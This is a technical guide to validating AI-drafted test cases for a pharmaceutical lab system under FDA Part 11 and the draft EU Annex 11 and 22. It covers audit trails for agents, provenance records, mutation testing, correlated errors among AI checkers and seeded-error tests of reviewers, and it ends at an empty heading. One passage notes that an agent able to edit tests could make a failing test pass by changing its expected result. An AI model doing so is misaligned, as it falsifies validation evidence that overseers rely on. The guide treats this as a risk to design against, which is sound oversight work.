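eCFR's *Part 11* (1997) is the binding US rule on electronic records and signatures. It covers records that other FDA regulations require and that a company keeps electronically. Four provisions matter most here:

- Under section 11.10(e), secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails record the entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier information, and the company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself.
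- Section 11.10(k) requires revision control for system documentation, with an audit trail of its development and modification in time order.
- Under section 11.50, a signed record shows the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship.
- Section 11.70 requires a link between signature and record that prevents anyone from moving the signature to another record by ordinary means.

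Under the European Commission's 2011 annex, companies need only consider whether to have an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. The Commission's binding regulation for veterinary medicines keeps that choice but requires manufacturers to record who created, changed, confirmed or deleted data, and when.

The European Commission's draft Annex 11 would make an audit trail mandatory in systems where users can change data, settings or access privileges. The software would prompt users for a reason whenever they change a value. The audit trail would stay switched on. Only an administrator not involved in manufacturing activities could switch it off, and doing so would create an entry. The text is not final. In the minutes of a June meeting, EMA (2026) expected the companion annex on AI to be published in early 2027.

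In its non-binding software assurance guidance, FDA recommends that a validation record include the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, the testing, any issues, a conclusion, who tested and when, and an approval where appropriate. FDA's sample record, about a page long, covers a spreadsheet that graphs quality problems. The tester typed text into a number field and got an error, so the company restricted the field to numbers and repeated the test. FDA also prefers system logs and audit trails to screenshots of results that the software already stores.

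That sample would be enough for a test that a person wrote, but it doesn't record where an AI-drafted test came from.

### When the user is an AI agent

Under clause 12.1 of the draft Annex 11, the audit trail would log "all manual user interactions". An agent that changes a LIMS setting through a programming interface does nothing manually, so on a literal reading its change could go unlogged. The 2011 annex is broader because it refers to all GMP-relevant changes and deletions, whoever makes them. The draft's glossary also defines an audit trail by the events it lets someone reconstruct. A company should therefore log an agent's changes at least as fully as a person's.

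An ordinary audit trail records changes to data, so it misses much of what an agent does. An agent can go wrong without changing anything, for example by reading an outdated specification or failing to find the risk assessment. Its log should include the instructions it received, the documents it opened, the tools it used and what they returned, the drafts it discarded, and any work it passed to another agent.

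If the agent works through an analyst's account, the audit trail attributes changes to the analyst, who never saw them. Under the draft, every user would have a unique, personal account, and a shared account that isn't read-only would violate data integrity. This rule was evidently written for people, but the same principle works for agents. Each agent gets its own account, and each entry also names the person who started the task. For scheduled tasks, the company names a responsible person in advance.

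An AI agent cannot sign a record, because under Part 11 an electronic signature belongs to one individual and is legally equivalent to that person's handwritten signature. An entry reading "approved by drafting agent" is therefore only a log entry, not a signature.

The draft's principle of least privilege, which gives users only the access their job needs, should also apply to agents. A drafting agent needs to read approved documents and write to a draft area. An agent that runs tests needs to enter data in a test copy of the LIMS, but must not be able to edit the tests. If it could do both, it could make a failing test pass by changing the expected result. Managers should also include agents in their regular access reviews, because no staff departure prompts anyone to close an agent's account, and it can easily stay open after the project ends.

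### The provenance record, field by field

Regulators have not prescribed the contents of the provenance record. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would require records of human review in some cases but does not list what they should include. The following fields would let an investigator reconstruct most of what happened:

| Field | What to store | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Supplier, exact version and where the model ran | To find other outputs from a faulty version |
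| Settings | Degree of randomness, available tools and access | To repeat the run as closely as possible |
| Instruction template | Version number and the complete text sent to the model | To tell a faulty instruction from a faulty source |
| Source documents | Name, version and hash of each, with the passages supplied | To see what the model had and what it lacked |
| Raw output | The unedited draft, in a read-only file | To separate the AI's errors from people's errors |
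| Human edits | Each change, with the person, time and reason | To see what people corrected or introduced |
| Check results | Each automated check, its version and its result | To see what the reviewer already knew |
| Reviewer | Name and role | To know whom to ask |
| Decision and reason | Approve, amend or reject, and why | To judge whether the review addressed the risk |
| Time | Date, time and time zone of each event | To put the events in order |

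A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if somebody edits even one character. Version numbers alone are less reliable because somebody can replace a file without giving it a new number.

Software should fill in almost every field, but people have to supply the reasons. If the author types the model version from memory a week later, the record is not contemporaneous and may be wrong.

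The company should also keep discarded drafts, or at least count them. If an author generates a test eight times and stores only the last attempt, the tool appears to have succeeded the first time. Suppliers may delete their logs long before the company is allowed to delete the test, so the company should immediately copy what it needs into its own archive.

### A completed record for the URS-042 test

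This is the record for TC-118, the test that the reviewer rejected. The names and technical details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | TC-118, draft test for URS-042 |
| Account | Drafting agent 02, started by Tomas Reid, validation engineer |
| Model and version | Supplier's drafting model, version 4.2, hosted by the supplier |
| Settings | Randomness 0.2, no web access, read-only access to approved documents |
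| Instruction template | "Test from requirement", version 7, full text attached |
| Source documents | URS-042, version 3 (hash 9f3a…c21e); configuration specification, version 2 (hash 41d7…08bb) |
| Documents not supplied | Risk assessment |
| Raw output | Four steps, read-only file (hash e05b…63f4), one attempt |
| Human edits | Reid corrected a menu name in step 3 because the supplier had renamed the menu. Saved as version 1. |
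| Check results | The quoted passage exists in URS-042, version 3. No step uses a second account. |
| Reviewer | Lena Vogt, LIMS specialist, technical reviewer |
| Decision | Reject |
| Reason | "Would pass if the old value or reason were missing, or if an administrator could edit entries. See lines 2 to 5." |
| Time | 12 October 2026, UTC+2: drafted 09:14, edited 09:31, rejected 14:20 |

The record shows that the author improved the draft without noticing the gap. It also lists the missing risk assessment, so the team can later supply that document and see whether the drafts improve.

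A test for a menu colour can have the same record, except for a shorter reason from the reviewer, because the software fills in most of the record with no extra effort.

### Drafts, baselines and lapsed signatures

The raw AI draft should stay unchanged, and every edit should create a new version. Reviewers can then see the differences between what the AI wrote, what the author submitted and what the company approved. These differences also help to improve the tool. For example, if people keep adding a check on the old value to audit trail tests, somebody should revise the instruction template.

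A baseline is a set of exact versions that the company approves together. For the LIMS, it would contain the requirements, risk assessment, specifications, tests and software version. Suppose the company approves version 4 of URS-042, which limits users to a fixed list of reasons. The old baseline still shows what the company tested before release. The new baseline cannot be complete until somebody resolves the suspect links. If the company just kept the newest version of every document in a folder, it could have an October requirement beside a June test, both with valid signatures.

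Clause 13.8 of the draft Annex 11 would require that a signed record either cannot be modified or clearly appears as unsigned after a change. Software can detect changes by storing a hash of the record with the signature and recalculating it whenever somebody opens the record. If an agent tidied the spacing in 200 approved tests overnight, all 200 would lose their signatures, because an extra space changes the hash just as replacing "refuses" with "accepts" would. It is better to deny agents write access to approved records. If signatures do lapse, the reviewer can look at the differences and sign again.

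A change to URS-042 does not invalidate the signature on its test, because the test's text is still what the reviewer signed. The suspect link warns people that the test may no longer match the requirement.

### Git or a document system?

Git, a version control system commonly used by software developers, saves a snapshot of a whole set of files each time somebody commits a change. It calculates each snapshot's identifier from the snapshot's contents and history, so altering an old snapshot changes every later identifier. A snapshot can serve as a baseline, and anyone can compare two snapshots line by line.

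Git alone is a poor fit for Part 11. Users can enter any author name and date on their own computers, and people with enough access can rewrite the history on a server. A cryptographic signature on a commit does not record whether the signer wrote, reviewed or approved the content. Git's line-by-line comparison also works badly for Word files and screenshots.

A document-based quality system is usually better at controlling roles, signatures and retention. But it often versions each document separately, so somebody has to assemble the baseline by hand.

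A company can combine Git with its quality system. It keeps requirements and tests as text in a Git repository on a server that verifies users' identities and blocks changes to history. People then sign a page in the quality system that shows the identifier of the repository snapshot. Similarly, the draft Annex 11 suggests printing a hash on the signature page when people sign electronic records in ink. A small company that approves a few dozen documents a year may not need Git, provided that its document system keeps the raw AI drafts.

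### What can a company reproduce?

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same instructions might produce a test with five steps on one run and seven on the next. Reducing the randomness makes the output more consistent, but a hosted model's output may still vary because of small rounding differences in the supplier's computers.

*AI in GMP*, an article by the consultancy EY, argues that good manufacturing practice requires traceability, change control and the ability to reconstruct decisions, but not identical outputs. This is a reasonable reading of the rules in force. Part 11 requires validation to ensure "consistent intended performance", but a company can define that performance as the share of drafts that are adequate, not as identical wording. However, the draft Annex 22 would require identical outputs in critical applications.

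EY also wants companies to be able to trace why an AI chose some data and left out other data, and relies on controlled sources, logs and version control for this. Those measures can show which documents the model could access and which it opened, but not why it chose one over another.

| Item | Can the company reproduce it later? | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Yes, exactly | The program and its inputs |
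| Output of a static, deterministic classifier | Yes, with the same software | The model file and its inputs |
| Draft from a language model the company hosts | Approximately, over repeated runs | The model file, the full provenance record and the raw output |
| Draft from a hosted model the supplier has retired | No | The full provenance record and the raw output |
| The reviewer's judgement | No, because the reviewer now knows what happened | The locked first judgement, the decision and the reason |

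Retiring a model does not invalidate the tests it drafted. A good test for URS-042 still detects a faulty audit trail. But once the supplier switches the model off, the company can no longer rerun it to find out why a mistake occurred, so it should finish any open investigations first.

### Which changes should trigger retesting?

Under the draft Annex 11, a company's contract with a service provider would cover the release of new versions and the company's opportunity to test them first. For a language model, the contract should also fix the version, set a notice period and keep the old model available for some time alongside the new one. Without that overlap, the company cannot compare the two models on the same tasks.

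Under PIC/S's draft Annex 22, a company would evaluate any change to a model, its system or the process around it, and would fully justify a decision not to retest. Those clauses cover deterministic models, but they are a sensible starting point for a drafting tool:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version or supplier | Run the full test set before use. |
| New instruction template or settings | Retest every kind of output that the change could affect. |
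| New site, product or type of source document | Add cases of that kind to the test set, then run them. |
| New tool or permission for an agent | Check what the agent can now do, including what it should not. |
| Corrected spelling in a template | Run a few cases, or record why no test is necessary. |

Even small edits to instructions deserve some caution, as the research on trace links showed.

Suppliers can also change a hosted model without announcing it. To detect this, a company can have the tool draft tests for the same 20 requirements every month, five times each, and count the adequate drafts. Suppose the count falls from 90 to 80 out of 100. If the drafts were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in 20 comparisons. But drafts for the same requirement tend to share mistakes, so the evidence of a change is weaker than that. The company should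 run more cases before it blames the supplier, and review the tool's new drafts more closely in the meantime.

The draft Annex 22 would also have companies record which data they used for testing, when, and how many times. This matters because a team that keeps adjusting its template until the same 20 requirements pass learns little about how the template will perform on other requirements.

### Reviewing the audit trail

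If an agent writes 50 log entries for each of 400 drafted tests, the log has 20,000 entries. Reading each entry for five seconds would take about 28 hours, most of the 40 hours the team had to review the tests themselves.

The draft Annex 11 acknowledges that reading every audit trail entry may not be effective. Clauses 12.5 to 12.8 describe a targeted review instead. A written procedure sets out who reviews what and when, and the reviewer is not directly involved in the activities under review. The reviewer concentrates on changes that could indicate a breach of good practice, including repeated activities and omissions, and checks the reasons people gave for changes. The review normally takes place before the company releases the batch.

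For AI-drafted validation documents, the corresponding deadline is approval of the validation report. The reviewer could search for these patterns:

- Somebody, or an agent, changed a record after its approval.
- An author generated a draft many times before one passed the automated checks.
- A second reviewer approved a draft that the first had rejected, with no change in between.
- Many approvals give the same reason, word for word.
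- Somebody changed the template or settings halfway through a package.

Each pattern can have an innocent explanation. An author may generate a test ten times because the first nine were poor, which is a sign of care. The reviewer has to look at the drafts to find out whether that is what happened.

Even a complete audit trail cannot prove that a reviewer thought about the test. A reviewer who works through the steps and misses a fault can leave the same entries as one who confirms all seven claims while distracted by a phone call. To learn what reviewers catch, the company has to measure their detection rates.

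### Are opening times and edit counts useful evidence?

The length of time a page was open can reveal some nominal reviews. If a reviewer signs a high-risk test with seven claims after 20 seconds, the company should ask how they reviewed it, although they may have studied a printed copy or just reviewed a nearly identical test. An 18-minute opening is much weaker evidence of a careful review than 20 seconds is of a nominal one, because it shows only that the page was open.

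Edit counts are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who changes nothing may have received a good draft, and one who makes 60 changes may have improved only the wording. Checking whether the edits changed what the tests could detect is more useful.

Both figures become less informative once managers set targets for them. Reviewers can leave pages open without reading them or make trivial edits, and the most conscientious may waste time on sound drafts to avoid looking careless. A company can reduce this incentive by using very short times only to select reviews for a second look and keeping both figures out of performance appraisals.

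Viewing times also raise privacy problems. In the EU, times linked to a named reviewer are personal data, so the company needs a lawful basis for collecting them and must tell reviewers how it will use the data. It should also delete the times when it no longer needs them, which is difficult if they are stored in an audit trail that it must keep for as long as the test record.

The company can avoid this conflict by keeping viewing times in a separate log with a short retention period. FDA's guidance for device makers supports this separation, because it treats routine activity logs as outside Part 11 when a company does not need them as evidence of validation. But if the company shows an inspector the viewing times to prove that a review was careful, it is using them as evidence and can no longer delete them after the short retention period.

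## How much of the checking can software or a second AI do?

The automated checks in the provenance record for TC-118 gave correct results, but a person still had to spot that the test was inadequate. Software can do more than these checks, for example by running a test on a deliberately broken copy of the LIMS. A second AI can also look for errors, but it often misses the same ones as the first.

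### Checks that need no AI

Five kinds of deterministic check, each of which applies a fixed rule, are useful for AI-drafted documents:

| Check | Example of a pass | What the pass does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reference resolution | Section 4.3 of the supplier's manual exists. | That section 4.3 supports the test step |
| Identifier and version matching | The test cites the current version of URS-042. | That the test covers what this version requires |
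| Required fields | Every step has an expected result. | That the expected results are right |
| Terminology | "Analyst" is a role in the specification. | That an analyst is the right person to try this step |
| Recalculation | The mean of 98.2, 99.1 and 97.9 is 98.4. | That the laboratory method calls for a mean |

Software checks the four-hundredth test as thoroughly as the first, but a pass guarantees only that the document satisfies the rule as programmed. TC-118 could still pass all five kinds of check.

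The rule can also be wrong. A script that reads section numbers as decimals treats 4.10 as 4.1, so it will accept a reference to a section 4.10 that doesn't exist. If a check crashes or cannot open the manual, the software should report a failure instead of skipping the check.

In one narrow case, when people type in critical data, the European Commission's 2011 annex allows either another operator or "validated electronic means" to check its accuracy. For drafted documents, software checks work best before the review, so that the author can correct the mechanical errors and the reviewer can concentrate on the rest.

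### Breaking the LIMS on purpose

Mutation testing shows whether a test can detect a fault. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains the usual terms. A mutant is a copy of a program with a small deliberate change. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different output on the mutant than on the original program; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

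A validation team can do the same with a copy of the LIMS:

1. Run the drafted tests on the unchanged copy.
2. Introduce one fault and confirm that it has taken effect.
3. Run the tests again with the same expected results.
4. Restore the copy and introduce the next fault.

For URS-042, the team could switch off the reason field and let an administrator edit the log. There are two ways to switch off the field, which give different results:

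| State of the copy | TC-118 | Test A (two analysts, two changes) | Test B (blank reason) | Test F (attempts to edit an entry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reason is optional | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Reason field is missing | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass |
| Administrator can edit entries | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

TC-118 passes every time, so its mutation score is zero out of three. Tests A, B and F together detect all three faults. Test A misses the fault that makes the reason optional, because both analysts type one anyway.

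A failure counts as detection only if it happens at the right step. If test F fails because the administrator's password has expired, it has not detected the editable log. The team should keep these results apart from the formal test results, so that nobody mistakes a deliberate fault for a real one.

### What do mutation scores predict?

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known real bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, the models whose tests killed more mutants also detected more of the real bugs (a correlation of 0.863 across 13 model configurations). The correlation was weak among sets of tests written by the same model. Models that wrote more tests did not reliably kill more mutants.

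A company could therefore use mutation scores to compare drafting tools, but a small difference between two packages from the same tool means little. For a single requirement, the faults that the tests miss matter more than the score. If a test of URS-042 still passes when an administrator can edit the log, the test has a gap, however many other faults it detects.

Mutation testing cannot reveal a fault already in the system. Zhao and colleagues, like Charoosaei and colleagues, found that models given faulty code sometimes write tests that pass only if the faulty behaviour is present.

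Mutation testing normally starts with tests that pass on the original program, which excludes any test that exposes an existing bug. A validation team doesn't yet know whether its LIMS is correct, so it should investigate any test that fails on the unchanged copy instead of discarding it.

Surviving faults can also help the AI write better tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a research tool that returns surviving mutants to the model, and a system at Meta that creates mutants of a particular kind and writes tests to kill them. A validation team could tell its drafting tool that TC-118 still passes when an administrator can edit the log. The team should withhold some faults, though, because the AI may otherwise write tests that detect only the faults it has been shown.

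### What if the company cannot change the code?

Most companies buy their LIMS and cannot alter its code, but they can still deliberately introduce many faults. The team can create a fault by changing any setting in the configuration specification, such as whether a reason is mandatory. It can also change user roles, disconnect an instrument or feed in bad data.

If the LIMS has no setting that lets an administrator edit the log, a database administrator could alter an entry in the test copy after the tester has exported it for test F. The test should then fail when the tester compares the entry with the export. A failure would show that the comparison works, but not that the tester tried every way of editing an entry through the LIMS itself.

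Old versions of the software are another source of faults. If the supplier's release notes list a fix for an old value missing from the audit trail, the team can run its tests on the version before the update to see whether they catch the fault. For other faults inside the code, the team can ask for the supplier's mutation testing results. A customer of a shared cloud system may have no access to the database or to old versions, and can then introduce faults only by changing the settings.

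There seems to be no published guidance on deliberately breaking purchased GxP software. The time required also limits how often a company can do it. At half an hour per fault, trying three faults for each of 100 high-risk tests would take 150 hours. Trying one fault against several related tests saves time, as does automating the tests. Even so, mutation testing is best kept for high-risk functions such as the audit trail. The team should delete the broken copy afterwards so that nobody uses its configuration for the live LIMS.

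### The case for a second AI

A fixed rule cannot determine whether a test is adequate, and somebody has to think of a fault before the team can introduce it. A second AI can help with both. It can read 400 tests in minutes and might point out that none of them uses an administrator account. It is useful even if it is no better than the human reviewer, as long as it finds some errors the reviewer would have missed and doesn't raise too many false alarms.

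Models sometimes correctly answer questions that other models get wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A company could have a person review the answers on which models disagree, but with 15 models that person would also have to review many correct answers.

The fear that AI favours its own work may also be exaggerated. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies did not separate bias from quality. A strong model may prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's because they are better. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were biased against corrections to their own drafts that software had verified as correct, and found little or no bias.

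### The case against

Henrichmann accepts that a second model can be a valuable control, but only if it is genuinely independent of the first (Henrichmann and O'Connell). Two models from similar families with similar instructions share assumptions and blind spots. Henrichmann considers this apparent second opinion worse than none, because it makes people feel safe.

There is good evidence that different AI models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar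 errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing a second AI from another supplier to check the first therefore helps less than one might expect, and could help even less as models improve.

On the questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

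Adding AI judges therefore brings less new information than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. With independent errors, fewer than one such item would be expected. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous.

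Models can be particularly bad at checking their own output. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models checked answers to questions about medical images. On average they accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself, even though the researchers hid where each answer came from. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, they corrected at most 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers on any dataset.

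These studies used quiz questions, forecasts, ratings and medical images rather than validation documents, and the strongest current models would probably make fewer errors. But the results are still a good reason not to let one model draft, approve and revise a test before any outside review.

### How many errors do two checkers let through?

Suppose each of two checkers finds 80 percent of the errors. If they are independent, the second also finds 80 percent of those the first missed, and 4 percent of all errors get through (0.2 × 0.2). If the second finds only 30 percent of those the first missed, 14 percent get through (0.2 × 0.7).

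| Per 100 errors | Independent | Shared blind spots |
|---|---:|---:|
| First checker finds | 80 | 80 |
| Second checker finds, among those 80 | 64 | 74 |
| Second checker finds, among the other 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Second checker finds in total | 80 | 80 |
| Neither finds | 4 | 14 |

The second checker has a detection rate of 80 percent in both columns, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure in either case. The company needs to know what share of the first checker's misses the second one finds. Even with shared blind spots, the second checker reduces the escaped errors from 20 to 14, which may be worth its cost, but a company that assumed the two checkers miss errors independently would expect only four to escape.

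The same calculation applies if one of the checkers is a person. An AI that finds only the errors an experienced reviewer would find anyway saves time but adds little protection.

### How to make the second check more independent

A company can vary the model, the sources and the task. Changing the model is easy, but the research on shared errors suggests it isn't enough.

Giving the drafting and checking models different sources can prevent both from copying the same mistake from the LIMS configuration. The checking model should receive URS-042, its risk assessment and the relevant regulation, but not the configuration or the drafting model's explanation.

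The checking task also matters. Jin and colleagues had the model answer the question again without seeing the original wrong answer, but it gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0 percent of cases. A narrower check worked better. They turned the difference between two competing answers into a small question about the image, which the model answered without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1 percent of the right ones.

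For TC-118, a better question than "Is this test adequate?" is therefore "Which step checks the old value in the audit trail? Give its number or answer 'none'." Asking the same kind of question about each of the seven claims in URS-042 also helps catch omissions, which AI checkers often miss.

The second AI can also propose faults for the team to try on the copy of the LIMS. If it suggests that an administrator might switch off the audit trail, a tester can switch it off and run the drafted tests. The result then depends on how the LIMS behaves rather than on whether two models agree.

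### How should a company validate the checker?

The 2011 annex requires a documented assessment of whether automated testing tools are adequate. In *Questions & Answers on EU GMP Guideline Annex 11*, which reports answers from a 2011 conference, a German inspector and an expert from Bayer said the effort depends on the type of tool and how critical the tested system is. They did not generally expect complete validation. The FDA guidance requires validation of such tools, but usually with less effort because they often carry lower risk.

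The company can test a deterministic check by preparing two documents for each rule, one that breaks it and one that satisfies it, and confirming that the software tells them apart. An AI checker needs a larger test, and the company can borrow the approach of PIC/S's draft Annex 22. The draft calls for acceptance criteria, independent test data and verification of the correct answers, for example by several experts. It also advises against generating test data with AI, which makes particular sense for a checker because AI-written errors may be easy for another AI to find.

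Real errors from earlier projects are better test material. The company should report the results separately for each kind of error, because a checker that finds every invented reference may miss most omissions. It should also count false alarms. If the checker wrongly flags 10 percent of 380 sound tests, somebody has to look at 38 tests unnecessarily.

The most important result is how many of the human reviewer's past misses the checker finds, but a company may know of only a few misses. If the checker finds six of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 15 to 52 percent. A supplier's figures cannot make up for the small sample, because they don't cover what this company's reviewers miss.

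### The effect of a "checked" label

A reviewer who sees "Checked by AI" on a draft may read it less carefully. No published experiment appears to have tested such a label on validation reviewers, but people often check less when they share the work with a colleague or a machine.

A lower detection rate could cancel the benefit of the second AI. Suppose a package has 20 errors and a reviewer working alone finds 70 percent, so six get through. If an AI checker first removes ten and the reviewer still finds 70 percent of the rest, only three get through. But if the label lowers the reviewer's detection rate to 40 percent, six get through, as before. The rate might fall even without a label, because the remaining errors may be harder to find.

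The software should therefore show what it checked instead of a green tick. For TC-118, it could display "All cited sections exist. Not checked: whether the test would fail if a user could edit the log." It should also hide the second AI's findings, including "no problems found", until the reviewer has saved a first judgement.

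## How can a company tell whether its human review works?

A company can measure its reviewers by giving them documents with known errors and counting how many they find. Makers of injectable medicines test people in this way before letting them inspect vials for glass, fibres and other particles. No rule in force requires such a test for document reviewers, but much of the method applies to them.

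### How drug makers test the people who inspect vials

To look for particles, an inspector swirls each vial and views it for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. The United States Pharmacopeia's chapter 〈1790〉, *Visual Inspection of Injections*, calls this a probabilistic process, meaning an inspector may find a particle on one occasion and miss it on the next. *Filling the Pharmacopeial Gaps of Visual Inspection* (Narhi, Bou-Assaf and colleagues, 2021) summarises studies that put spherical test particles of known size into containers. The chance of detection was under 5 percent for particles smaller than 50 micrometres, rose to 70 percent between 50 and 100, and exceeded 95 percent for most particles above 200. Real fibres can be harder to see than these spheres.

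FDA's draft guidance *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) recommends testing inspectors on a mix of good and defective units. Defective units should typically make up no more than 10 to 20 percent of the set. Trained inspectors first confirm that they can see each defect under normal conditions. FDA also wants the quality unit to control the set, hide which units are defective, and decide in advance what counts as a pass and what happens after a failure.

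*Visual Inspection of Injectable Products* (Shabushnig, 2022) describes a typical test set of 300 to 500 units with 30 to 50 defects. New inspectors should pass three times in a row, wrongly reject no more than 5 percent of the good units, and requalify at least once a year. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide, expects new inspectors to find every critical defect and a predefined share of the major ones.

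A detection score means little without a description of the defects. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, three technicians found all the visible particles, but the glass particles measured 224 or 600 micrometres. For machined products, *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* (2021) puts the share of defective items found at 50 to 80 percent.

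The test set can also be wrong. *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set* (van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch hospital pharmacy that used to test its inspectors with vials rejected from production. Some inspectors could not find the recorded defects, and nobody knew whether the inspectors had missed them or the particles had dissolved. The pharmacy now makes its own defects from stable materials, and two qualified people confirm every vial. It codes the vials in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so inspectors cannot memorise the numbers.

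### Where documents differ from vials

An inspector who checks three or four vials a minute finishes Shabushnig's typical set in one to three hours. Reviewing 300 high-risk test cases at 18 minutes each would take 90 hours, so a company can collect far fewer results per reviewer.

Documents are also easier to remember than vials. A company can test inspectors with the same vials for years, but a reviewer who has found the missing administrator account in one test will recognise it next time.

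Experts may disagree about whether a document contains an error. In an experiment reported in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), researchers altered 34 of an AI's ratings of teaching videos to see whether experts would notice. They later discarded eight because the expert consensus was unclear or the video alone did not show whether the rating was wrong. A company that plants errors to test its reviewers should therefore first have two experts independently confirm each error against the approved sources.

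A company can estimate how hard an omission is to notice by borrowing a method that Julius Knapp developed for vials around 1980. Omissions have no physical measure of difficulty like the size of a particle. In Knapp's method, several inspectors examine the same vials repeatedly, and the share of inspections in which they reject a vial is its probability of rejection. Likewise, a seeded error that two of ten reviewers find is harder to notice than one that nine find.

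### Designing the seeded errors

The best errors to plant in a test of reviewers are ones that the company's own AI has made and its reviewers have missed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems are likely to make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to identify. A validation manager who invents the errors from memory could therefore test reviewers on the wrong kinds of mistakes.

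Invented errors also tend to be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The reviewers found the first batch so easily that the test could not be used to compare them. Deleting text produced subtler errors. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their key measure.

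For the LIMS tests, a set might include these seeds:

| Kind of error | Seed | Consequence | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Test F no longer tries the administrator account. | Critical | Hard |
| Wrong expected result | In test A, the second entry should show an old value of 98.2 instead of 99.1. | Critical | Hard |
| Vague step | "Verify that the audit trail functions correctly" replaces a check of the reason field. | Major | Moderate |
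| False report | A test result includes a screenshot from an earlier run. | Critical | Moderate |
| Invented reference | A step cites a section that the supplier's manual does not have. | Major | Easy |
| Wrong label | A step gives the old name of a menu. | Minor | Easy |

The company should record each error's consequence and how hard it is to spot in separate columns, because a critical error can be easier to spot than a trivial one. It should also report detection rates for each kind of error. Otherwise, a reviewer could score well by finding every wrong menu name while missing more serious errors.

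The set also needs drafts without errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that uses one clean copy of each paper to count false alarms and spreads 12 planted errors over three other copies to keep the density of errors realistic. A company can do the same with test cases.

### How often should errors appear?

Seeding errors at a realistic frequency makes the test very long. If 5 percent of AI drafts contain a serious error, a set with 20 seeded errors needs 400 drafts, or 120 hours of review at 18 minutes each. Companies also compromise on frequency when they test vial inspectors. PharmTech's *Improving Visual Inspection Practices* gives typical rejection rates of 1 to 2 percent in production, well below the 10 percent common in test sets. Since people miss more errors when errors are rare, a test set with many defects probably makes reviewers look better than they are.

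One workable plan is to qualify each new reviewer on 100 high-risk drafts with 20 seeds, which takes about 30 hours. The reviewer then spends one day each quarter on 26 drafts, usually with two or three seeds and occasionally with none. This adds about ten results per reviewer each year, so a team of six would collect about 60 and use 24 working days in total.

### Where the test takes place and what reviewers know

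Seeded errors belong in a separate copy of the review software, disconnected from the live quality system. If a seeded test got into the live system and somebody ran it for the record, the company would have created a false validation record on purpose. The copy should look and work like the real software, but it should block exports and its signatures should have no effect outside it. Someone in the quality unit who has no delivery deadline keeps the list of seeded errors. That list and the results are genuine records, so the company should keep them under its normal controls.

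In the EduPanel experiment, the researchers told the 12 experts that the AI could be wrong, without telling them that anyone had altered its ratings. Withholding this is reasonable in a single study with volunteers, but in a permanent programme employees would soon find out and might feel deceived. The company should tell reviewers that it seeds errors, where it does so and what happens to the results, but not which drafts have errors or how many there are.

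Reviewers will then know when they are taking a test, and will probably be more careful than usual. Shabushnig recommends testing vial inspectors at the end of a shift, when they are most tired. Posset and colleagues doubt that this works, because an inspector whose job may depend on the result is too nervous to show the usual fatigue. ECA Academy's *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* recommends at least making the test as long as a normal session. Even so, a seeded test measures how well reviewers can do at their best.

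A company can check its reviewers' everyday work by having an expert review a random sample of approved documents again. Vial manufacturers do something similar when they inspect every unit and then reinspect a sample of the accepted ones. Suppose the expert examines 50 approved high-risk tests and finds serious errors in three. The best estimate is that 6 percent of approved high-risk tests have such an error, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 17 percent. The expert will miss some errors too, so the true figure may be higher.

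After each seeded session, the company should show the reviewer every error they missed, beside the passage that reveals it, and let them argue that a planted error was unfair. If most reviewers miss the same kind of error, the company should change what they see on screen before sending them for training.

### How much does a score prove?

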